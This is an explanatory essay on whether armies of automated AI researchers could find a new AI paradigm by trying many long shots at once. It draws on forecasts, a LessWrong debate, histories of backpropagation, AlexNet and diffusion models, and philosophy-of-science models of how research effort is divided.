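# Could huge numbers of automated researchers find the next AI paradigm by trying many long shots at once?

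## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

An automated researcher is an AI system that can propose, run and interpret research with little human help. Some forecasters expect AI companies to use enormous numbers of these systems to do AI research. Most of the effort would go into improving methods that the companies already use, but some would go into neglected lines of research. Nearly all of those neglected lines would fail, but a few might succeed, and one might replace today's way of building AI.

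Such forecasts use copies as their unit, where a copy is one running instance of a model. All copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers the network learned in training, but operators can give them different instructions, tools and memories.

### One research cycle

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reduced the job of an AI researcher to a loop in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read essay on the future of AI. The researcher reads the literature, thinks of a question, implements an experiment, interprets the result and starts again. Suppose an automated researcher proposes that a small change to a network's layers will make training more stable. It writes the code, trains two small models that differ only in that change, and compares their errors on text neither has seen. It then drops the idea, adjusts it or tries it on a larger model.

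In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide this work into experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results) and experiment implementation (coding, running and monitoring). They expect AI to master implementation first, because code is easier to check than a choice of question. They describe a typical month at an AI company in which one big training run uses most of the computing power and several teams share the rest. Ideas are first tested in tiny runs that expose bugs, and the promising ones are then tested in larger runs.

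### Refinement and paradigm jumps

A paradigm is a field's shared basic approach. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn made the word famous in 1962. The current paradigm in AI is to train a large neural network on a lot of data, then refine it with reinforcement learning, in which the network makes attempts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

A refinement improves results within an existing approach. A clear example is the residual connection, which changes a network layer's output from f(x) to f(x) + x, so that the input x is also passed on unchanged. This made very deep networks much easier to train and left the rest of the approach as it was. Aschenbrenner cites it to show how simple some of the field's biggest gains have been.

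A paradigm jump replaces the basic approach with another that does much better. Computer vision went through one in the early 2010s. Until then, engineers had specified by hand which features a program should look for in a picture, such as edges and corners. Deep networks learned their own features from data, and much of the engineers' skill in designing features lost its value.

The transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, is a borderline case. It replaced networks that read a sentence one word at a time with a network in which each word can draw directly on the others. Within deep learning it looks like a refinement, because researchers kept using the same basic training methods, but a whole family of systems descends from it. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander arranges the field's landmarks as a family tree and asks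 how far back the common ancestor of today's models and some future, more general AI lies. By Alexander's account, Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, thinks that deep learning may be enough but that language models are not. Gary Marcus, another critic, expects that deep learning will need to be combined with a different kind of method.

How much the claim demands depends on how large a change counts as a new paradigm. Aschenbrenner points out that the first transformer was trained on eight graphics processors (GPUs) for a few days. If a change of that size counts, automated researchers have to find the sort of thing that a small team once found with modest equipment. They have to find something much rarer if only changes like the rise of deep learning count.

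Alexander also supplies a rough baseline, using Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a wait will probably go on for about as long as it has already lasted. After t years of waiting, the chance of waiting at least s more years is t/(t + s). The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives even odds of an equally big advance within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, it gives even odds within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. A handful of events is weak evidence for a forecast. Still, a big advance may well come without large numbers of copies, so the claim has to be that the copies would bring it sooner.

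A direction is a line of research that needs many experiments, such as building networks that learn by the rules the brain uses. Halving the learning rate doesn't count, because it only changes a parameter setting. A long shot is a direction with a small chance of success and a very large payoff if it succeeds.

### Who expects this, and on what grounds

Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 million automated researchers came from a short calculation that assumed tens of millions of GPUs by 2027, at about a dollar an hour each. If a dollar buys 33,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), those GPUs would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 in an hour, so the GPUs would match somewhat under 200 million people, and Aschenbrenner set half of them aside for experiments. He expected this workforce to compress ten years of algorithmic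 progress into one, but said explicitly that this required nothing totally novel. He mentioned new architectures almost in passing, when he remarked that the copies could run 100,000 experiments a year at the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote their forecast as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. They gave the leading company the equivalent of 10 million H100s (a standard AI chip) in 2027 and assumed it would use 5% of this to run automated researchers. That would be enough for 200,000 copies, each producing about 400 tokens a second. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to that forecast, puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later.

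Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explicitly added new paradigms to the story. Restating the argument of *AI 2027* for a sceptic in 2025, Greenblatt described 200,000 AI copies working at forty times human speed, equivalent to about eight million workers. In this account, the copies would surpass people at all of AI research, including the discovery of new paradigms. (Greenblatt assumed they would use a fifth of the company's computing power, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a twentieth. Greenblatt also called the scenario's numbers more aggressive than Greenblatt's own median view.) In a separate debate about AI safety, Greenblatt argued that AI might become vastly superhuman without any new paradigm, but granted that new paradigms would probably arrive first anyway, if only because AIs would be doing so much research.

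For comparison, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research told the AI news site Transformer that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today (*When AI starts writing itself*).

These estimates concern the size of the workforce and are little evidence of whether it would find a new paradigm. More researchers can speed up the refinement of existing methods, but may not help as much with a paradigm jump. Greenblatt has pointed out that people can improve training data, attention, optimisers and low-level code mostly independently, and that the gains multiply. Ten separate improvements of 10% give a total improvement of about 2.6 times. A new paradigm may not be divisible into separate gains like these, and a nearly complete one may well perform worse than the method it is meant to replace.

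*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a 2025 essay, makes a similar distinction. Work within the paradigm mostly has a ground truth, such as whether the error went down, so an AI system can discard failed attempts and keep trying until something works. A better paradigm would take a theoretical breakthrough, and trend lines can't be used to predict when that will happen. The essay does describe one way blind search might work. If AI could settle any formal question in mathematics, a researcher could propose one formalisation after another of a poorly understood subject, check which theorems follow from each, and perhaps stumble on the right theory.

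### The argument between Helm-Burger and Ruthenis

In January 2025, two commenters argued over wide search under *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Thane Ruthenis doubted that AI was about to speed up AI research dramatically, arguing that the field was short of computing power and good judgement, not engineers' hours. Ruthenis then invited Nathan Helm-Burger, who was more bullish, to reply.

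Helm-Burger agreed with all of this "to some degree" but turned to a different kind of experiment. Testing a minor tweak on a very large model takes a lot of computing power and little of a researcher's time. Testing many unfamiliar ideas at small scale takes little computing power and a lot of researchers' time, so cheap researchers would help there. Helm-Burger guessed that companies spent about 63% of their computing power on training, 33% on running finished models and 4% on experiments. A company that stopped training and moved that share to experiments would have about sixteen times as much computing power for experiments.

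Helm-Burger, who has a background in neuroscience, suggested two places to look. One was the study of the brain, because mice still learn some things better than current models do. The other was old ideas in computer science that nobody has explored with modern computing power. Helm-Burger doubted that researchers at the big companies spent even 1% of their time on either, because their current approach seemed to be working and retraining in an entirely different field would take a great deal of effort. Automated researchers would not face that difficulty: "They can search everything, and quickly."

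Ruthenis "very much" agreed with Helm-Burger that the big advances lie outside the areas the major companies are searching. They disagreed about what it takes to pursue a direction once someone has picked it. When a new architecture fails, it takes experience to tell whether it has a bug or is fundamentally flawed, and to know which adjustments would defeat the point of the experiment. Researchers call this judgement taste. Ruthenis thought that a new approach needs someone with taste who commits to it and pushes hard, and that workers without taste would miss great ideas and pass bad ones along. If junior-level workers could do the job, the companies could hire them and do it now. So Ruthenis suspected that Helm-Burger was really forecasting the benefits of searching more broadly, with automated researchers as "an unrelated feature".

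Helm-Burger more or less accepted that description, with a confidence of "maybe 75%", and explained that much of the optimism came from specific, untested ideas of Helm-Burger's own. If proper experiments had shown that those ideas didn't work, Helm-Burger would have expected general AI in five to ten years rather than two or three. The two still disagreed about using language models to suggest new directions. Helm-Burger conceded that the suggestions were mostly poor, but held that they were easy to produce and not too hard to filter. Ruthenis expected the filtering to use up the attention of senior people, which was the scarcest resource.

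The hiring objection is strong against mediocre automated researchers but weaker against good ones. Greenblatt, in the same thread, described workers who cost almost nothing, run ten times as fast and never stop, and no company can hire people like that at any price. Alexander offers a simpler explanation of why companies have not tried many long shots at once. He argues that they will not risk new paradigms while making language models larger keeps working, and that if progress stalled they would turn to proposals they already have. If he is right, companies do neglect new paradigms, but as a business decision, and a company with a million copies of an automated researcher could keep making the same decision.

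### Five premises

The case for a paradigm jump through wide search rests on five premises:

1. Good directions lie neglected. At least one line of research that could lead to a much better approach has few people on it, or none.
2. Copies are cheap enough to staff such directions in large numbers.
3. The copies spread out over different directions.
4. The copies can test directions at an affordable cost, and someone recognises a success when it comes.
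5. The jump does not need a long chain of steps, each of which has to wait for the result of the one before.

All of this assumes automated researchers good enough to be worth running in large numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher is itself a scientific problem, for instance because research requires learning from far less data than present methods need. In that case, people assisted by AI coders would have to make one major discovery before the wide search could start.

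The argument only works if some promising research directions are neglected. If good people are already working on every direction worth following, more searchers will mostly repeat their work. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes makes the bold claim that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has discovered. He argues that the human brain proves such a thing is possible, and that a system built on it would need remarkably little computing power to train. If Byrnes is right, testing the right idea would also take little computing power. But the less it takes, the harder it is to explain why tens of thousands of human researchers have not found the idea, and Byrnes lists this among the objections to answer.

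The argument also requires that someone recognize the breakthrough, because one that goes unnoticed among 200,000 reports doesn't advance the field. Having enough computing power is more a matter of degree. A shortage, which Davidson considers the strongest objection to a rapid software-driven takeoff, would reduce the number of directions the copies can test in a year.

The copies need to spread out across different directions to some extent, but they do not have to do so on their own, since a manager, human or artificial, could assign the directions. Partial overlap would only shrink the effective workforce. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat sameness this way, multiplying the rate of progress by a factor between 0.25 and 0.95. That seems reasonable for refinement, but it may be too lenient for long shots, where all the copies could share a blind spot that covers the direction that matters. Ilya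 Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has doubted that copies of himself would add much.

The price of each copy affects only the speed of the search, because more expensive copies would mean trying fewer directions at once. The evidence that copies can be cheap looks good. In the LessWrong thread, Greenblatt estimated that fifty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year, or $8,000 each, if each were busy a quarter of the time. Greenblatt later estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of nine to forty each year.

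A long chain of dependent steps would also slow the search without ruling out success, because fast copies would still finish each step sooner. But much of that success would then come from speed rather than from trying many ideas at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that, with computing power fixed, making every researcher thirty times faster would speed up progress about sevenfold, and that having thirty times as many researchers would add only a further factor of three. A claim with a deadline, such as Aschenbrenner's decade of progress in a year, depends on the premises about speed as much as on the others.

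## Did researchers' neglect delay earlier breakthroughs in machine learning?

The premise that good research directions are neglected is easier to check for the past than for the present, because people now know which old directions were good. A breakthrough can come late because nobody has had the idea, because few people followed it up after it was published, or because the people pursuing it have too little data or computers that are too slow. Extra researchers help when an idea is missing or ignored, but much less when computers are too slow, since until quite recently chips got faster for reasons that had little to do with AI.

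Neural networks, the basis of the current paradigm, were delayed at different times by the lack of each of these things. Diffusion models, the method behind many image generators, are a shorter and simpler example.

### The perceptron and backpropagation

In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold. After a wrong answer, a simple rule changes the weights to move the sum towards the correct side of the threshold.

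In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what these machines cannot do. The best-known example is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The perceptron must fire for either input alone, so a > t and b > t. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so t ≥ 0. But then a + b > 2t ≥ t, so it also fires when both inputs are on, when it should not.

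A layer of hidden units between the inputs and the output removes the problem. One hidden unit can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are, and the output unit can subtract the second signal from the first. But researchers had no good way to train a hidden layer, because the perceptron's learning rule requires knowing the correct output of each unit. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would prove "sterile".

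Mikel Olazaran, who studied the controversy for the journal *Social Studies of Science*, disputes the usual account, in which the book showed that neural networks were a dead end and researchers sensibly left. Researchers at the time interpreted the results in quite different ways. Olazaran attributes the official verdict to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming explicit rules and symbols, which had its own system for distributing money and authority. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, the field rewrote the official history. In The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert mockingly retold the standard version as a fairytale about two sister sciences. If Olazaran is right, much of the neglect after 1969 had institutional causes, and researchers who did not depend on those institutions could have made up for some of it.

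What the field lacked was backpropagation. The network computes an output, compares it with the right answer and then works backwards through its layers using the chain rule of calculus. For a weight that feeds a hidden unit, the calculation is:

effect of the weight on the error = (effect of the output on the error) × (effect of the hidden unit on the output) × (effect of the weight on the hidden unit)

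In backpropagation, one backward pass calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and it takes about as much computation as two forward passes. The obvious alternative is to nudge each weight in turn and measure the change in error, which takes 10,000 forward passes per example for a network of 10,000 weights. Backpropagation needs units that respond smoothly, because a hard threshold doesn't show which way to move the weights.

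Seppo Linnainmaa published the general procedure behind backpropagation in 1970 as a way to track how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. He did not apply it to neural networks. Paul Werbos proposed doing so in a 1974 thesis. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that hidden layers trained this way learn useful features by themselves, and the method finally spread. In a timeline in *Lecture 18*, Finn and Anari (2020) credit Werbos with the training method and the 1986 trio with popularising it.

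For about twelve years, then, the idea was in print and few people used it. The computers of the 1970s could in principle have run it, judging by the network that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes. That network had 9,760 weights and needed about 64,000 pairs of multiplications and additions to read one digit. Training took 167,693 presentations of a digit. If each backward pass took twice as many operations as a forward pass, training required roughly 64 billion arithmetic operations. The CDC 6600, a supercomputer on sale since 1964, could do at least a million a second, so in principle it could have finished within a day. The machine cost millions of dollars, and somebody would have had to digitise thousands of handwritten numerals. But the demonstrations of 1986 were much smaller than LeCun's network and would have needed far less.

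The delay between 1974 and 1986 looks mostly like neglect, although one objection is that neural network hardware would have cost too much. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong history of the dispute, argued that early computers were affordable because they reused one small arithmetic unit for everything. A neural network needs a great many connections, so special hardware for it would have used unaffordable amounts of silicon. That seems right for any large network, and it explains why neural networks could not have taken over computing in 1975, but it doesn't explain why so few people tried small ones.

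### The long wait for AlexNet

The next delay is harder to blame on neglect. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network to see how much of the later progress had come from ideas. The original took three days to train on a Sun workstation, while Karpathy's version took about 90 seconds on a laptop. The original images of digits seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank images from a later collection to the same 16 × 16 pixels. His version misread 4.1% of the test digits, compared with 5.0% for the original.

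Karpathy then added modern techniques while keeping the amount of data and the size of the network fixed:

| Change, each added to the ones before | Digits misread, out of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| Faithful copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| Modern measure of error | 87 |
| Modern optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) | 72 |
| Training pictures shifted by up to a pixel | 43 |
| Dropout (randomly silencing units in training) and simpler units | 32 |

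Techniques from 33 years of research thus removed about 60% of the errors. Training took almost four times as long, so the improved network would have taken nearly twelve days to train in 1989, which was feasible. Using seven times as much data without the new techniques cut the errors to 54, and combining the two cut them to 24.

Karpathy then ran out of improvements. Some of the most important later inventions, such as residual connections, only matter in much larger networks. A tiny image transformer did worse than the old design. He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer.

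Karpathy's result probably overstates what extra researchers could have done in 1989, because he already knew which techniques to try and they would have had to search for them. At most, they would have built a better digit reader.

Meanwhile, interest in neural networks collapsed again. In Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, LeCun describes the following years as a "black period" in which people mocked neural networks as well as ignoring them. He stopped working on them between 1996 and 2002 and developed an image compression format instead. Neural networks were certainly neglected if even one of their main inventors left them for six years. But data was also expensive, with no huge internet archives to draw on, and LeCun (2019) wrote in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software had greatly influenced progress in the field.

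The turning point came in 2012 with AlexNet, a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton that sorted photographs into a thousand categories. Its error rate was 15%, compared with 26% for the best competing system. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games, using 1.2 million labelled photographs from a collection called ImageNet.

Training AlexNet took about seven million times as much arithmetic as LeCun's 1989 training run. LeCun's workstation would have needed around 60,000 years to do it, and the fastest supercomputers of 1989 would have needed several years. By 1997 the world's fastest computer, which the US government had built to simulate nuclear weapons, could have done it in about a week. AlexNet was therefore physically possible in the late 1990s, but nobody would have paid for that much computing to test an idea as poorly regarded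 as LeCun's, and ordinary researchers had to wait for cheap graphics cards.

Researchers also had to wait for a large collection of photographs. VentureBeat's *10 years on, AI pioneers Hinton, LeCun, Li say deep learning revolution will continue* dates Fei-Fei Li's invention of ImageNet, one such collection, to 2006, and her team released it in 2009. Graphics cards about half as fast as AlexNet's were on sale by 2008. A team convinced that deep networks would work could therefore have built something like AlexNet in 2009 or 2010, two or three years early. Someone could perhaps have assembled the photographs a few years sooner, but not long before the web was full of pictures.

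The widespread belief that deep networks were hard to train did hold researchers back somewhat. In 2006 Hinton and colleagues made it easier by training one layer at a time on unlabelled data, which persuaded some people to try again. Simpler hidden units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, later made layer-by-layer training largely unnecessary. These units need almost no computing power, and anyone could have tried them in the 1980s. But when Karpathy put them into the 1989 network without the other changes, they made no real difference, so researchers who tried them early might well have seen little reason to continue.

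### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to make pictures by learning to remove noise. Training starts with a real picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

The picture is almost clean when a is close to 1 and almost all noise when a is close to 0. A neural network takes the noisy picture x and the noise level as input and predicts the noise, ε. Its score is the squared difference between its prediction and the real noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats this many times.

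Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues took the idea from statistical physics and introduced it in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). They tried it on small problems such as handwritten digits, tree bark and artificial pictures of overlapping circles, and they released their code. Their method beat the previous record on the circles. On the digits it looked about as good as a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other, one to make fake pictures and the other to spot them. It scored 317 bits, just behind the GAN's 325.

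Image researchers chose GANs. Four years later, Song and Ermon (2019) reached nearly the same method from another branch of mathematics in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*. Their network learns which way to change a picture, at many levels of noise, to make it more probable. It achieved an FID of 25.3 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. FID measures how far a batch of generated pictures is from real ones, so lower is better.

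In 2020 the method began to improve quickly. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) wrote in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet shown that diffusion models could make high-quality pictures. They connected the 2015 method with Song and Ermon's and reached an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10, better than most published systems of any kind. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) improved the network and used a second network, trained to recognise objects, to steer each picture towards the desired category. They reached an FID of 4.59 on 256 × 256 pixel photographs, against 6.95 for BigGAN-deep, the best GAN.

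Researchers were not waiting for hardware in the five years between 2015 and 2020. Ho and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model in 10.6 hours on hardware they compared to eight V100s, the standard AI chip of 2017. Their larger models took about 3 to 13 days on the same equipment. Two papers report comparable figures for earlier systems. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) used 32 GPUs for 60 hours, and *Progressive Growing of GANs* (2017) used eight V100s for four days.

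| System | Year | Pictures | Training, in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated PixelCNN | 2016 | Small photographs | 80 (older GPUs) |
| Progressive GAN | 2017 | Large faces | 32 |
| BigGAN-deep | 2018 | 128 to 512 pixels wide | 64 to 512 |
| Diffusion | 2020 | CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide | 3.5 |
| Diffusion | 2020 | 256 pixels wide | 21 to 101 |

Even if a 2015 GPU were only a tenth as fast as a V100, the CIFAR-10 run would have taken 35 GPU-days, less than half of what the PixelCNN run used in 2016. Ho and colleagues also did most of their tuning on CIFAR-10 and then reused the settings for larger images, so the search for good settings took little compute too.

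The 2015 method needed a good network, a better training target and somebody who cared enough to combine them. Ho and colleagues took most of their network from work published between 2015 and 2018, including a design for analysing medical images and a component of the transformer. With this network and a training setup close to the original one, the FID was 23.7. Holding constant one quantity that the network had previously learned improved it to 13.2, and predicting the noise with a simple squared error improved it to 3.17. A well-known GAN from 2018 scored 21.7, so an up-to-date network alone would have made the 2015 method roughly competitive, and two fairly small training changes would have put it far ahead.

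Researchers had reasonable grounds for working on other models. Many judged this family of models by how well it could compress pictures. The original diffusion model needed up to 5.4 bits per colour value on CIFAR-10, while the 2016 PixelCNN needed about 3. Compression was also a slightly misleading guide to picture quality. Ho and colleagues got their best pictures by training with a simple squared error, which gave slightly worse compression than the original training objective, so anyone tuning for compression would have rejected it. Diffusion was slow too, since each picture took a thousand passes through the network, compared with one for a GAN.

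Dhariwal and Nichol suspected that GANs were ahead partly because researchers had "heavily explored and refined" their designs. When they refined diffusion models with similar care, GANs lost their lead. One of their diffusion models beat BigGAN-deep on the 256-pixel photographs after 126 GPU-days of training, compared with an estimated 128 to 256 for BigGAN-deep. They also credit the 2015 paper by Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues with an early version of their steering method. Diffusion is therefore a fairly clear case of a published idea that could have worked sooner, perhaps by 2016 or 2017, if more people had worked on it. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues mentioned another neglected idea in passing, a related method of Hinton's from 1995 that had remained largely unexplored for nearly two decades.

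### What simultaneous discovery suggests

Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. In machine learning, David Parker and Yann LeCun each found backpropagation for neural networks around 1985, shortly before a 1986 paper made it famous. This suggests that people find ideas once the right conditions exist, and that any one researcher matters little.

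The gap between the first and second independent discoveries of an idea gives a rough estimate of how much time more searchers would have saved. Suppose that once an idea is possible, people find it independently at a steady average rate of once every g years. Then the expected wait for the first discovery and the expected gap between the first and second are both g years. Doubling the number of searchers would halve the expected wait, so a ten-year gap suggests it would have saved about five years. If two people found the idea in the same year, the world probably did not wait long for it, and doubling the searchers would have saved about six months.

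By this measure, backpropagation and diffusion models look less inevitable. Eleven years passed between Werbos's thesis and the cluster of discoveries in the mid-1980s, and four between the first diffusion paper and Song and Ermon's. The clusters came at the end of these gaps, when cheap workstations or strong image networks were available and interest had returned. The measure is only suggestive, because there are so few discoveries and later authors could read earlier work. But the repeated discovery of backpropagation shows that having the idea was not the hard part. People had to find it again because hardly anyone had noticed it the first time, and automated researchers that can read everything ought to be good at finding such overlooked work.

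### The neglected ideas that nobody remembers

Hindsight is a more serious problem for the optimistic reading. Jürgen Schmidhuber opens the *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) by remarking that some events come to seem more important to some people over time. The diffusion paper was one of a few hundred at its conference. Most of the others also got little attention, and histories leave out the ones that deserved none. A searcher in 2015 could not have picked out diffusion in advance and would have had to try many of the other papers' ideas too.

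Suppose 200 ideas had looked as promising as diffusion did, and researchers had given each one fifty training runs of the size that Ho and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. That would have taken 35,000 GPU-days, or about a hundred V100s for a year. A large company could easily have paid for that, but it would have had much more trouble finding 200 good researchers willing to spend a year on something that would probably fail. So the neglect was less foolish than it looks in hindsight, though a wide search does not look hopeless in this case.

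It is just as hard today to tell a neglected breakthrough from one of the many ideas that will be forgotten. In 2022 Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which trains networks without backpropagation. It has not replaced backpropagation. Some people on LessWrong wondered whether backpropagation's success was keeping researchers away from alternatives, while others thought the new algorithm would at best make training a bit faster.

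### Would someone have found it already?

A broader objection is that if a much better paradigm existed, someone would have found it by now, given how much money is at stake. Steven Byrnes, who believes that such a paradigm does exist, concedes a good part of this in *Foom & Doom 1*. Technologies with huge profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened many years earlier. But Byrnes lists some inventions that did come late:

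- wheels on suitcases
- the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has its thickest part closer to the hands
- Bitcoin
- arguably, nuclear chain reactions

Byrnes adds that a simple answer can still be hard to find. For decades researchers were confused about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple and elegant framework.

The list shows that late inventions happen but not how often, since Byrnes picked the examples for being late. The suitcase and the bat are also poor comparisons with AI, because anyone could have tested them in an afternoon and few people were looking, whereas tens of thousands of people are looking for better AI methods. Some of them have already built alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, that roughly match it but don't do much better. One commenter on Byrnes's essay took this to mean that the remaining gains come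 mostly from scale. Another replied that the alternatives may share a limit because they all belong to the same overall approach, in which case their results aren't evidence about very different approaches.

Byrnes also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem that had stayed unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians had hardly neglected it, which supports Byrnes's point that strong incentives do not guarantee a quick answer.

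The history of AlexNet suggests a better reply to the objection than the history of suitcases does. In 2025, another commenter on the essay estimated that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000, and would cost about $30,000 five years later. If finding a new paradigm requires experiments of that size, hardly anyone could afford to look for it until recently, so past failure to find it is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. But in that case, people may also find it fairly soon without millions of automated researchers, as these experiments get cheaper.

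### How many years could extra searchers have saved?

More researchers would probably have saved three or four of the five years by which diffusion models were delayed. They might have saved up to twelve years for backpropagation in neural networks. For AlexNet, they might have saved two or three years, or a little more if they had also collected photographs. These are rough judgements, and the typical saving is likely to be smaller, since all three cases are famous partly because people think they came late.

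The years saved do not simply add up, either. If backpropagation had caught on in 1974, researchers might have had working digit readers by the early 1980s. They would then have waited for cheap graphics cards and the web, as they did anyway. An earlier success might have persuaded someone to pay for special chips or a big collection of pictures, which could have brought later advances forward by several years, but probably would not have brought AlexNet forward by twelve.

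The evidence that neglect delayed breakthroughs is strongest for advances about as big as diffusion, which replaced the leading method in one area using equipment that many laboratories already had. For a jump as big as deep learning, extra researchers might have saved a few years out of several decades. Automated researchers would start with far better hardware than anyone had in 2012, and they could draw on every neglected paper written so far. If good ideas typically go unused for around five years after they become practical, a wide search could quickly find a backlog of them. After that, progress would depend on new ideas and new hardware.

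## Why do scientists leave directions untried, and what does a wider search gain?

Most researchers who passed over diffusion models in 2015 had sensible reasons. A community can explore too little even when all its members reason well, as the philosopher Kitcher (1990) showed in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* with a story about eighteenth-century chemists. The evidence favours the older of two theories of burning by 51% to 49%, so every rational chemist works on it. Then one experiment reverses the odds, and they all switch at once. Kitcher thought a ruler would have wanted some chemists on the less likely theory all along, since such a small lead is a poor reason to put everyone on the same theory.

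In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents, and only a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift. Kitcher argued that their persistence was good for geology, even if it was unreasonable.

### How prizes spread people out

Kitcher also gave a mathematical version, in which chemists choose between two methods of finding a molecule's structure. If n chemists use a method, their chance of success is

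p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Each additional chemist adds less than the one before. Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and p is 60% for the better method and 30% for the worse one. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that at most one method can work, so the two chances add up.

| Chemists on the better and worse method | Chance that someone finds the structure |
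|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 60% |
| 57 and 43 (the best split) | 83% |
| 72 and 28 (everyone wants to win a prize) | 81% |

A chemist who picks the method more likely to work will join the other 99, but one who wants a prize has to consider the competition. If everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win, a chemist's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. As more people use the better method, each one's chance falls, and people move to the other method until neither offers a better chance. Chemists who care only about fame therefore come close to the split that a wise planner would choose.

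Science does reward people roughly like this. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit and everyone else gets almost none, however close they were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explained the rule as a way of distributing effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. It pushes some scientists towards less crowded projects.

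Prizes work less well when a method needs many people before it produces anything. A lone chemist who switches to it will achieve nothing, so in a large community everyone may keep using the existing method. Kitcher's solution was the laboratory head, who can move a whole team at once. A company that runs automated researchers could do the same by reassigning thousands of copies overnight.

### Followers and mavericks

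Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, used a computer simulation to study how scientists should search. The simulation used a grid of 10,201 squares, each representing one approach to a research topic. A square's height represented the importance of what a scientist would learn there. The grid was flat except for two hills. Simulated scientists started on the flat part and could see only the squares around them.

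"Followers" preferred squares that others had already visited, if those squares were higher. "Mavericks" avoided visited squares. "Controls" climbed hills and ignored everyone else. The mavericks did much better than the other two groups. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, while ten followers never did. Adding a few mavericks to a crowd of followers seemed to make the followers more productive.

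*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) shows that most of this came from programming errors in the original code. A follower was supposed to move to a visited square only if it was higher, but the code also allowed moves to visited squares of equal height. On flat ground, a follower would step onto a new square, return to the one it had just left because that square now counted as visited, and repeat this forever. A different error made the controls stand still 98% of the time on flat ground.

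With the errors fixed, ten followers found both peaks in 79% of runs and ten mavericks in 75%. In groups of 100, the controls had explored 67% of the hills after 200 steps, compared with 37% for mavericks and 23% for followers. Mavericks no longer made followers more productive.

Alexander and colleagues also tried more rugged landscapes, where changing one part of an approach can alter the value of the others. Copying other people's successful changes helped on some but made no difference on others, and nobody knows in advance which kind a real research topic resembles. The researchers added that mavericks may do badly if scientists make mistakes, because a maverick will avoid a peak that an earlier visitor misjudged. Diffusion models in 2015 were arguably such a peak, since the first attempt used a weak network.

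*The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (Thoma, 2014) reports a simulation that is more favourable to dividing the work. Dividing it helped as long as scientists were not too inflexible about changing topics or too ignorant of work unlike their own, and it helped more when they were more flexible and informed. Automated researchers should be both flexible and well informed, since they do not need years of retraining and can read very widely. Still, these simulations are weak evidence about real research. In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, for example, trying an approach uses no resources.

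### Copies without careers

Weisberg and Muldoon suspected that it is harder for a person to be a maverick than a follower. Followers can borrow their neighbours' techniques and equipment, while mavericks have to do more for themselves and take a bigger professional risk. A junior researcher who spends three years on a long shot that fails may have trouble finding another job. Automated researchers have no careers, so they don't face this risk.

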